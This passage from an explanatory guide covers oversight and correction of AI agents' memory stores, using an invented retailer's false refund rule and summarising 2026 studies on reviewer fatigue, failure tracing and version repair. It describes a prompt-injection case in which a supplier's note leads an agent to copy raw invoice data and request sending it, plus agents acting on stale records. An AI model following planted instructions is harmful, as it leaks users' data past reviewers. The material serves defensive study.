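| A fifth chosen by subject | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |

All these numbers are invented, and the figure of eight in twelve is the least certain, because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, people labeled 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. It is therefore worthwhile to read a few randomly chosen proposals as well, to estimate p for the retailer and check whether the selection overlooks some kind of mistake.

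### How well people review

The last column of the table assumes that a reader catches three-quarters of the false proposals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measurement for actions rather than memory entries. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks for permission to send. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the file was created.

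The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
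| The same with the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the effect of arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Their participants were unpaid and recruited through social media, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. A reviewer at the retailer, who sees only one false proposal in fifty, might well be less alert.

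The study is still relevant to how the retailer should present proposals. A proposal that says only "refunds under $500 need no approval" is like the study's short description, and people who saw only the short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. Reviewers would take longer to read a proposal shown with the manager's message and the official limit, but the median times suggest that 45 seconds would be enough. More information also made people somewhat more cautious about harmless requests. If the retailer's reviewer rejected 14% of good proposals, as the group with the fullest screen did with harmless requests, the retailer would lose about 83 useful lessons a day.

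An experiment in which volunteers make twelve decisions is probably too short to show the effects of boredom. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for up to seven months. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Across ten levels of reviewer experience, the rate rose from 27.9% at the lowest to 42.4% at the highest, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

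Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't exclude the possibility that approval rates rose because the agents got better. Two of their findings weigh against this explanation. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but this doesn't rule out improvement in the agents and could be a sign of it. The safest reading is that reviewers inspected less as they approved more, and that nobody knows how many bad changes this let through. The researchers suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate changes alongside later defects.

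Some people stop reviewing altogether when a system asks for approval too often, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval works well.

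Developers who supervise agents in their jobs also limit how much they review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits and wrote standing instructions before a task, planned it with the agent, and checked the result afterwards. They rarely watched an agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

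Many developers used shortcuts when they checked results. They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another developer, though, read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and recommend tools that show the intention and the proposed tests next to each change. Seventeen interviews, most of them at one company, can show that these habits exist but not how common they are, and both agents and habits may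 have changed since 2025.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the very abilities it needs. People who seldom do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it, and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, some of it on other kinds of automation, and it doesn't test its remedies on people who supervise agents. Several of them would fit the retailer's queue:

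- Reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's proposal.
- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and reviewers get related proposals in one batch.
- Reviewers take compulsory breaks, change tasks, and regularly handle customers' requests without an agent.
- Nobody who gains from an approval decides on it, and the company doesn't reward reviewers for the number of proposals they clear.
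- A supervisor slips known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely either. They concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down, and that an employer could use data on reviewers' attention to surveil them.

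Adding known errors would also let the retailer estimate d, the number missing from the formula above. If a supervisor adds ten false proposals a week and the reviewer stops six, d is roughly 0.6, although ten is a small sample. The supervisor must then keep the other four out of the live store.

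## Reading the store and tracing behaviour to an entry

Some false entries will get past any reviewer, and others become false after approval because a policy or a supplier changes. The operator therefore has to keep reading the live store, both in routine inspection, to find wrong entries before they do damage, and in diagnosis, to trace a bad action back to its cause.

### Routine inspection

A reviewer can begin by sorting all entries by author, date or subject. If one agent wrote twelve notes about refunds in an afternoon, the notes are easier to judge side by side than scattered through the store.

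Comparing versions shows which text has disappeared, which a list of current entries can't. Du describes "summarisation drift", in which each round of summarising discards details that rarely come up. In one example, a user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction may remain after one round but tends to be gone by the third, and the agent then makes the call. A reviewer would find no error in the remaining text, but a program that lists the sentences removed from each version would show the deletion.

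Contradictions are harder to find because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of entries. A store with 10,000 entries has almost 50 million pairs. If a program compares each entry only with the three most similar ones, there are at most 30,000 comparisons, few enough for a language model to check. This method would probably match "refunds under $500 need no approval" with any entry that gives the $50 limit. Confident wording is a poor guide to which entry is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, warns that a store can preserve a weak inference as if it were a stable fact.

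Retrieval counts can point to other problems. An entry that no agent has retrieved for six months may be obsolete, or it may be an important rule that the search never matches. If the retailer's official limit is filed under "goodwill payments", agents that search for "refund" may never see it. An entry retrieved in a third of all sessions may be very useful, or it may be so broadly worded that it matches unrelated tasks. The counts don't measure whether agents acted on the entries they received.

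### How far a random sample goes

Suppose a store has N = 10,000 entries, K = 20 of them are wrong, and a reviewer reads n entries chosen at random and recognises every mistake. Each wrong entry has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the probability of finding at least one is very nearly

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

For a sample of 100, that gives 1 − 0.99^20 = 1 − 0.818, or about 18%. To reach 95%, the reviewer needs (1 − n/10,000)^20 = 0.05. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so n is about 0.139 × 10,000, or 1,390 entries. At 45 seconds each, that takes more than 17 hours.

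Even then, the sample contains an average of only 2.8 of the 20 wrong entries. For a 95% chance of finding all 20, the reviewer would have to read all but about 25 entries in the store. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong entry they read. A reviewer who recognises three-quarters of them has a 14% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100, and needs to read about 1,850 entries to raise that chance to 95%.

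A sample with no mistakes is weak evidence that the whole store is correct. If nearly 300 of the 10,000 entries were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

The reviewer can do more good in the same time by starting with the entries that agents retrieve most. Suppose 500 entries account for 80% of all retrievals, and mistakes are equally common among them and elsewhere. On average, those 500 will contain one wrong entry, the same as a random 500, but correcting it would remove 80% of the occasions on which an agent reads something false. Correcting the mistakes in a random 500 would remove only 5% on average.

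Frequency alone would still put some dangerous entries last. The reviewer can allow for this by multiplying the number of retrievals by the likely cost of a mistake, as in this table of invented figures:

| Subject of the entry | Retrievals a week | Cost per use if wrong | Possible loss a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms for garden furniture | 300 | $0.20 | $60 |
| A courier's claims form | 40 | $5 | $200 |
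| The refund limit | 25 | $150 | $3,750 |
| The recall of a faulty heater | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The reviewer is guessing how much harm each entry could do, but the guesses only need to be good enough to put the entries in a sensible order. New entries have no retrieval count yet, so the reviewer has to rank them by possible harm alone.

### From a bad action back to an entry

Suppose the retailer discovers that an agent paid a $180 refund without approval. An investigator can work backwards in four steps:

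1. Find out which entries the agent retrieved. If the log of the session doesn't include the false refund rule, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the system instruction or the model's weights.
2. Find out which version of each entry was in force. Somebody may have corrected the rule since, so that it now reads $50 although the agent read $500.
3. Find out who or what wrote that version. The author may be an agent, an employee or a consolidation pass, and its other entries may contain the same mistake.
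4. Open the evidence. The log of session 2217 has the manager's message, which applied only to flood-damaged stock and only for that week.

The investigator now knows which entry was wrong but not necessarily how it became wrong. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, divide the work of a memory system into writing, updating, retrieving and answering. A stage is faulty if its input contains a fact that the task needs and its output doesn't. The source of a failure is the earliest faulty stage. Applied to the refund, with updating counted as storage and answering as reasoning, the test looks like this:

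| Stage | What may have happened | How the investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent left out "flood-damaged" when it wrote the note | The session log has the condition, but the first version of the entry lacks it |
| Storage | A later merge dropped the condition | An earlier version has the condition, but the current one lacks it |
| Retrieval | The search didn't select the entry with the correct limit | The correct entry is in the store but not in the agent's input |
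| Reasoning | The agent read the correct entry and paid anyway | The correct entry is in the agent's input |

A writing failure and a storage failure can leave the same false sentence in the store, and only the version history distinguishes them. The retailer would have to change its instructions for taking notes to fix a writing failure, and its merging procedure to fix a storage failure. In a reasoning failure, the agent already had the correct text in front of it, so the store may not need correcting.

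### How accurately models find the faulty stage

Jiang and colleagues studied assistants that remember conversations containing both text and images. A small model answered 467 of 1,711 benchmark questions incorrectly. The researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer became correct. This let them trace 394 of the failures, of which 38% came from answering, 34% from retrieval, 18% from writing and 10% from updating. An investigator who looked only for false entries would therefore have found nothing to correct in nearly three-quarters of the traced cases.

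That method requires the correct answer, which an operator often lacks. In MemDoctor, the model that built the memory diagnoses its own failures without the correct answer. The model lists up to four facts needed to answer the question and checks whether the retrieved records contain them. It looks for any missing fact among records that ranked too low for retrieval, then in earlier versions of the records. If it can't find the fact, or if every version has it wrong, the model attributes the failure to how the memory was written. The program accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence that the model cites is in the memory.

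To measure accuracy, Jiang and colleagues planted known errors one at a time and collected 247 wrong answers that resulted. The model had up to five rounds to name the stage at fault in each case, and after a wrong diagnosis it was told only that it was wrong. It named the right stage in at least one round in 67% of cases, so an operator who acted on the first diagnosis would be right less often.

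The model was least reliable on distortions, in which a plausible false value replaces the true one, such as $500 instead of $50. With feedback, it located 57% of them. Without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of them, because the false record supported the false answer. Distortions led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% after a harmless edit, and the model quoted the false record in 97% of those wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding an error that is consistent across all the records probably requires evidence from outside the memory. For the retailer, that evidence would be the official refund policy.

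A reviewer might also give priority to entries that are the store's only source on a subject. In the experiment, distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other record held the true fact, but by only 10 points when one did.

Finding the exact operation that failed is harder than naming one of four stages. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) modified four memory systems to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. Five of the researchers then identified the operation at fault in each of 160 failures. The best automatic method, which searched these records for text patterns, picked the same operation in 46% of cases, even though it was given the correct answer. A model that read the whole log at once did so in 19%.

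The best method's results ranged from 87.5% on a simple retrieval system to 7.5% on one that gave the model its whole history as input. It took about a minute per case, so it is a quick way to get a first candidate, but a person should check the candidate before changing anything.

### Entries that were true when written

The four stages don't cover an entry that was accurate at first and became false later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes software. The agent verifies a library and records that it passed. The library uses a model digitally signed with a certain key, and weeks later the user mentions that the key has been revoked. The library no longer passes, but a search for similar entries may never find the old one, because the user mentioned only the key and the entry doesn't mention it.

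In long simulated conversations, an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects that had failed because of something they depended on. When the memory writer and the agent could both see the entire store, the agent still published 25%. The researchers' system, Tether, adds a field to each recorded verdict that lists the exact versions of everything the verdict depends on. Before an agent reads a passing verdict, ordinary code follows these dependencies through the whole store. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the verdict appears to the agent as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

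With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of those objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. The benefit depends on recording the links correctly. When the user explained the dependencies in a different session from the one with the verdict, the rate of unsafe publication rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The retailer could use similar links. If a note on compensation depends on a courier's contract, the entry should name the contract and its version, so that the note is flagged when there is a new contract.

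Links help only if news of the change reaches the store. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, check stored records against the outside world just before a coding agent acts. In their example, an old record lists a branch of a project as unprotected, and the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's shared history. The branch is now protected, so project policy forbids this. StateWise handles the proposal as follows:

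1. It has the agent plan again with one relevant record removed or changed, to find out which records affect the proposed action.
2. It checks those records. For facts that a computer can observe, it looks up the present state without changing anything. For a developer's intentions, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects any wrong record, keeps the old value and the new evidence, and has the agent plan again.
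4. A separate check compares the new plan with the corrected records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a necessary record remains in doubt, the agent stops.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks, 125 that required an action and 25 in which the agent should have stopped. They changed one record per task and kept everything else the same.

| State of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
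|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the incorrect record made the agent safer but hardly more useful, because it still lacked the correct information. StateWise also did better than the ordinary agent did with a correct record, so part of its advantage must come from the additional planning, checks and questions. Observing no unsafe actions in 150 tasks is consistent with a true rate of unsafe actions of up to about 2%.

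On another set of 150 tasks, asking for approval of each action also prevented every unsafe action, but only 36.0% of the outcomes were correct, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. These experiments used simulated developer answers, and each task had only one faulty record. The researchers also had to specify in advance which records bear on which actions and how to check them. The retailer would have to do the same for refunds, for example by letting the system look up the official limit.

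Peng and colleagues looked for the same problem in 100 real sessions with coding agents. They found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept acting on outdated information despite evidence against it. A language model proposed the cases, and the researchers had the cited passages and their order checked. The problem probably occurs in practice, but the audit doesn't establish how often.

### Lessons with links to their evidence

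StateWise needs a source outside the store. The log of the session that produced a lesson is often enough to expose a mistake in the lesson. In a household game, one agent had a stored rule that a task with a lamp was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The log behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, so it followed the rule and failed a task it could solve without any memory.

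*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that lets an agent check the session a lesson came from. Each lesson links to a summary of why that session succeeded or failed, and to the full log. The researchers prompted the agent to follow the links if a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another or came from a failed session, or if an action failed. They compared this agent with one that received the same lessons without the links or the instruction to check them.

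Across eight sets of tasks, the researchers measured regression, the rate at which an agent with memory fails tasks that it usually solves without memory. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with links. But when they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the same tasks by chance. Both regression rates therefore include chance failures, so the two-point difference doesn't directly measure the harm avoided.

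Lee and colleagues had a language model judge why the agent, when given memory, failed tasks that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The judge attributed 26 failures to a wrong or inapplicable lesson when the agent had only lessons, and 13 when it also had links. It could read only the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure. With links, the average score on all tasks also rose from 87.0 to 90.2, at 17% higher cost per task.

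Opening the sources probably explains only part of the improvement. In three of the benchmarks, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. They also beat the comparison group in runs where they opened nothing. They reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to check may have made them more selective.

The study also tested only agents, so it provides no measurement of how much the links help human reviewers.

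### What the log has to contain

These methods work only if the system records the necessary information at the time. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 20 January 2027. Many of the fields in this table come from the draft, and the last two rows add what an investigator needs to know about retrieval.

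| Field | Question it answers | Value for the false refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and version number | Which text was in force? | Entry 831, version 2 |
| Author, and on whose behalf | Who or what wrote it? | Agent 17, for customer service |
| Time observed and time recorded | When was it true, and when did it enter the store? | 4 May, 14:11 and 14:15 |
| Evidence | What supports it? | Manager's message, session 2217 |
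| Method | Did the author copy, summarise or infer it? | Inferred |
| Parent entries and versions | What else does it rest on? | Refund policy, version 6 |
| Scope and period of validity | Where and until when does it apply? | Flood-damaged stock, until 10 May |
| Review status | Has anyone confirmed or disputed it? | Unverified |
| Retrievals | Which sessions received which version? | Session 2630, version 2, ranked first |
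| Near misses | Which entries ranked just too low? | Official refund limit, ranked ninth |

The draft has separate fields for the source's own confidence and a reviewer's later assessment. An entry can be unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected. Infantado and Leroux point out that "corroborated" means only that evidence or a review exists, not that the entry is true. Every change creates a new version, and the system records events such as updates and deletions in a separate ledger that it can only add to.

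The draft is weaker on retrieval, because reading an entry creates a ledger event only if the operator's policy requires it. Without such a policy, an operator who follows the draft could reconstruct every change to the refund rule but not know which agents had read it. Records of the near misses matter too, because without them an investigator can't tell whether the correct limit narrowly missed selection or was never a candidate.

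The software should fill in the author, the times, the version and the retrievals automatically. Only the agent can supply some of the rest, such as whether it inferred a rule or copied it, and it can be wrong about this as well as about the rule. Nothing protects the fields from deliberate falsification unless the system signs them. A reviewer who opens the cited session for a few entries a week would soon learn how often an agent's account of its evidence is accurate.

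## Correcting a wrong entry

The retailer has now traced the $180 refund to version 2 of entry 831. Someone still has to correct that entry without erasing what other agents have added to it, and then check whether the mistake has spread to other entries.

### The edit, step by step

In Anthropic's service, each entry is a text file with its own path, such as /refunds/limits.md. An employee can work on it in a web console, or a programmer can write a script that sends the same commands. Under Anthropic's current documentation, the correction goes like this:

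1. The employee lists the entries in the folder /refunds/ and finds limits.md.
2. The employee opens the entry and gets its full text, "Refunds under $500 need no approval", together with a hash, a short code that the service computes from that text.
3. The employee sends the new text, "Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval (refund policy, version 6)", along with the hash from step 2. The service saves the new text only if the hash still matches the entry in the store.
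4. The employee lists the entry's versions, newest first, and opens the top one to confirm that it contains the new text.
5. If the correction turns out to be wrong, the employee opens an earlier version and saves its text as a new edit.

The list in step 1 identifies entries by path, so the retailer would need a script that opens each entry to find every one that mentions "$500".

The hash prevents a correction from accidentally erasing a recent change, which would be easy to miss. Suppose the employee opens the file at 9:00, an agent adds the useful line "Customers must send a photo of the damage" at 9:02, and the employee saves the correction at 9:03. Without the hash, the agent's line would be lost, because an edit replaces the whole text.

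The service computes the hash with a standard formula, SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. At 9:03 the service compares the employee's code with the code of the text now in the store, and rejects the edit because they differ. The employee opens the file again, sees the line about the photo, and corrects the refund limit in the new text. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency, because nobody locks the file while working on it and the service checks for conflicts only when someone saves.

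The check is optional, and an edit without it overwrites whatever is there. Even with the check, an agent with write access could later put the false rule back, which is a good reason to move refund limits into a store that agents can only read. The operator can't add or remove a store while a session runs, so the move would protect only new sessions. A session that has already opened the file may also keep using the old text, because that text is now part of the model's input.

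Suppose the correction succeeds and becomes version 3. A week later, a colleague creates version 4 by adding a false statement, "Delivery charges don't count towards the limit". The service has no restore command, so the employee opens version 3 and saves its text again as version 5. The other four versions stay in the history. Restoring version 2 by mistake would have reinstated the $500 rule, so the employee should read an old version before restoring it. If the colleague had deleted the entry instead, the employee would have to create it again from the old text. Both fixes require that the service still has the old version.

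### Five kinds of correction

Replacing the text is only one way to correct an entry. The table compares it with four others, using the refund rule.

| Correction | What the store then contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval" | If the new text is wrong, only the version history has the old one |
| Append a newer statement | The false rule, and elsewhere "Correction, 18 May: the limit is $50" | An agent may retrieve the rule without the correction |
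| Mark as replaced | The new rule, and the old one with a label that keeps it out of retrieval | The search software has to respect the label |
| Add an exception | "Refunds above $50 need approval, except flood-damaged stock under $500, 4–10 May" | An exception to a false rule leaves the rule in force everywhere else |
| Delete | Nothing about refund limits | Agents have to guess, or may draw the same wrong lesson again from the log |

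Overwriting works well when the newest statement is also the right one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares it with a more elaborate method, which keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. On 385 questions about three long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, keeping the newest value did equally well. Most of the facts in those conversations came up once or didn't switch back and forth, so there was little conflicting evidence to weigh. But the retailer's false rule dates from 4 May and is newer than the refund policy, so a system that always kept the newest value would have replaced the correct limit with the wrong one.

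Appending keeps both statements and leaves the agent to work out which one applies. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how hard this can be for a model from the Qwen2.5 family, using 100 questions about facts that changed during a single long history. The model answered 19 correctly with no history, 37 with the full history, and 97 when given only the current statement for each question. The researchers treat the last figure as a diagnostic because they used the correct answers to pick the statements and also changed the prompt. Even so, the model could evidently use a correct fact when it was shown no conflicting statements.

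Labelling the statements by the order in which they arrived removes much of the difficulty. In a test reported in *MoM* (2026), a model received the stored facts that best matched each question, some of them out of date. Without labels, it answered 71% to 86% of simple questions correctly, depending on the length of the history. With labels, it answered 90% to 94% correctly, and the rate of outdated answers fell from as much as 37.5% to about 6%. The labels didn't help with questions that required combining several facts, where accuracy stayed below 20% either way. An operator who appends a correction should therefore at least date it, and preferably put it in the same entry as the statement it corrects.

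Marking an entry as replaced keeps the old text for people but withholds it from agents. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe such a status for single entries. It shows how to move an entry to an archive folder by renaming it, but the agent sees the whole store as one directory and could still open the file. To keep agents from reading the old rule, the retailer could copy it to a separate store that isn't attached to any session, then delete the original.

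Old text becomes valuable when a correction is itself a mistake. *MoM* also tests this with 140 sequences of statements. Each sequence gives a value, changes it to a false one, and later retracts the change without repeating the original value. A system that kept replaced values recovered the original in every case where it had accepted the false update. The same system recovered none when set to delete replaced values. Rereading the raw history recovered 97.9% when the retraction immediately followed the error, and 92.0% when 32 unrelated statements separated them.

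Keeping the old value doesn't guarantee that a system can restore it. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as links in a network, kept the original values and marked them as invalid, but it recovered none of them because it had no operation for making an invalid fact valid again. An operator who chooses a system for its version history should try restoring an entry before relying on that history.

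Deletion suits entries that no agent needs, such as duplicates. If a refund limit is wrong, deleting it still leaves agents without the correct one. In Peng and colleagues' coding tasks, deleting a wrong record made the agent safer but hardly more successful.

### When old advice is worse than none

In all these examples somebody knows the correct value, but sometimes an operator learns only that the stored advice has stopped working. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation. In each of 50 runs, an agent carried out 160 tasks, in four phases of 40, and had to pick the right tool for each task. The right tool stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, switched completely in the third, and switched back in the fourth. The agent received no notice of these changes, and the tasks looked much the same throughout. In a second version of the test,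 the agent's choice ran real software on real data files.

The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded during the complete switch.

| Method | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append every experience | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Keep the newest successful experience | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

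An agent that kept all its experience therefore did about a third worse than one with no memory. Overwriting was no better, because this version saved only successes. The agent followed the old advice and failed, so it had no new success to overwrite the old one.

TEPA files each piece of advice under a key that names its subject, here the type of task and file. It counts the observations that support the advice (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the probability that the advice is still valid:

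q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The program withdraws the advice if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would react slowly, because advice with ten confirmations starts at 11/12, or 0.92, and would need 25 failures to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws advice if its success rate over recent attempts falls below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes. Withdrawn advice goes to an archive, where people can still read it, and the program can reinstate it if new evidence supports it. When Zhou and colleagues switched withdrawal off, success fell from 0.950 to 0.211.

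The researchers also describe when memory does more harm than good. Suppose an agent retrieves the outdated entry in 60% of refund tasks and follows it in half of those. This adds 30 percentage points (0.6 × 0.5) to the error rate. The agent would do better with no store unless the store's other entries prevent at least as many errors.

These figures show what the danger is more reliably than how large it usually is. In both tests, fixed programs chose the tools, with no language model involved. The programs followed a stored tip whenever they had one, whereas a language model might stop following it after a few failures or ignore it from the start. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model on a benchmark of changing facts, where the new facts arrive as plain statements. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly with an append-only memory and 89.0% with either overwriting or TEPA, so overwriting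 is evidently enough when the replacement is known.

In another test, on users' preferences, a variant of TEPA that tries out new advice before adopting it did no better overall than an agent without memory. Withdrawing old preferences had removed the harm, but remembering preferences brought no measurable gain. The method also needs accurate keys. When 20% were wrong, success during the switch fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Tool types work well as keys, but an agent at the retailer might file one note under "refund limits" and a contradictory one under "manager sign-off", and the program would never compare them.

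The retailer's refund rule is easy to correct because the policy gives the right figure and an employee can write it in. But if a courier starts rejecting the claims form that the knowledge store recommends, nobody may know yet which form has replaced it. The employee should then withdraw the entry immediately, without waiting to find the new form.

### Errors that survive in other entries

Correcting entry 831 doesn't correct the conclusions that agents have already drawn from it. Suppose the false rule was in force for two weeks. One agent combined it with the price list and wrote "Refund damaged sofas at once, without asking a manager". Another read that entry and wrote "Promise sofa customers their money the same day". Both are derived entries, which agents infer or summarise from other entries. Neither contains the figure $500, so a search for it misses both, and agents keep following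 them after the correction. A consolidation pass that rereads them could even recreate the original rule.

Programmers worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that kept track of the reasons for another program's beliefs. Each belief had one or more justifications, which listed the other beliefs it rested on. A belief with at least one valid justification was "in", meaning the reasoning program could use it, and any other belief was "out". Doyle's program recorded the justifications that the reasoning program supplied and worked out the consequences when something changed, but it didn't judge whether a justification was good.

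Applied to the retailer's store, with invented entry numbers, the method works like this:

| Entry | Text | Rests on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 831 | Refunds under $500 need no approval | Session 2217 | Out |
| 840 | Most sofas cost less than $500 | Price list | In |
| 902 | Refund damaged sofas at once, without asking a manager | 831 and 840 together | Out |
| 955 | Promise sofa customers their money the same day | 902 | Out |
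| 960 | Reply to refund requests within an hour | 831, or separately the service policy | In |

An employee withdraws session 2217, the only reason for entry 831, so 831 goes out. The program looks up every entry that rests on 831 and finds 902 and 960. Entry 902 needed both 831 and 840, so it goes out too, as does 955, which depends on 902. Entry 960 has a second reason, the service policy, and stays in. Deleting everything that had ever depended on 831 would have removed 960, which is still a good instruction.

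A justification in Doyle's system can also require that some other belief be out. For example, the retailer could have an entry "Send flood-damaged returns above $50 to a manager", whose justification requires the refund policy to be in and the flood exception to be out. The entry goes out when the manager announces the exception on 4 May and comes back in when the exception ends. Nobody has to write it again, because the program keeps justifications even while they fail.

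Doyle's program also guarded against circular support. If the $500 rule depended on logs of unapproved refunds and the logs depended on the rule, each could keep the other in place after the manager's message had been removed. The program therefore accepted a belief only if its chain of reasons started outside the loop.

The method depends on complete records, and language models don't reliably provide them. An agent may write the sofa entry without mentioning that it has just read 831, and a consolidation pass may merge five entries but cite only three. Dependence is also looser in prose than in formal reasoning. If the retailer raised its limit from $50 to $60, an entry that depends on the limit might still be correct. An operator should use dependency links to list entries for review, not to delete them automatically.

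If a store has no such links, activity logs can serve as a rough substitute. Anthropic's service logs what each agent reads during a session as well as what it writes, so the retailer can find the sessions that opened entry 831 and list what they wrote afterwards. If 25 sessions a week read the rule for two weeks and each then wrote an average of 1.5 entries, the list will have 75 entries, which take just under an hour to check at 45 seconds each. Most will have nothing to do with refunds, but the list will include the sofa entry even if its author cited no source. The employee has to repeat the search from the sofa entry to find the promise of same-day payment.

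### Adding an exception safely

Sometimes a rule is right in general but wrong for one kind of case. At the retailer, the $50 limit was correct, and the manager had made a real exception to it for one week. If an employee rewrites the general rule to allow for the exception, the new rule may give wrong results in cases where the old one was correct.

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen dealt with this problem in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990). They drew on experience of maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney, where changing one rule could disrupt others. They argued that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context more than they explain how they reached it, and that the justification changes with the context. An expert's correction should therefore apply only in the context that prompted it. Their method, ripple-down rules, leaves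 existing rules unchanged. It attaches an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer and stores the case that led to the exception.

Suppose the retailer's Rule 4 sends refunds above $50 to a manager. The case stored with it concerns a customer who wanted $120 back for a lamp that didn't match her curtains. On 5 May, Rule 4 sends a $300 claim for a flood-damaged table to the manager, who says that the agent should have paid it. The correction then goes as follows:

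1. The program shows the employee how the table claim differs from the lamp claim. The amount, the product, the reason and the date are all different.
2. The employee picks the differences that matter: the stock is flood-damaged, the amount is under $500, and the date falls in the week of 4 May.
3. The program adds an exception to Rule 4 with these conditions, and stores the table claim with it.

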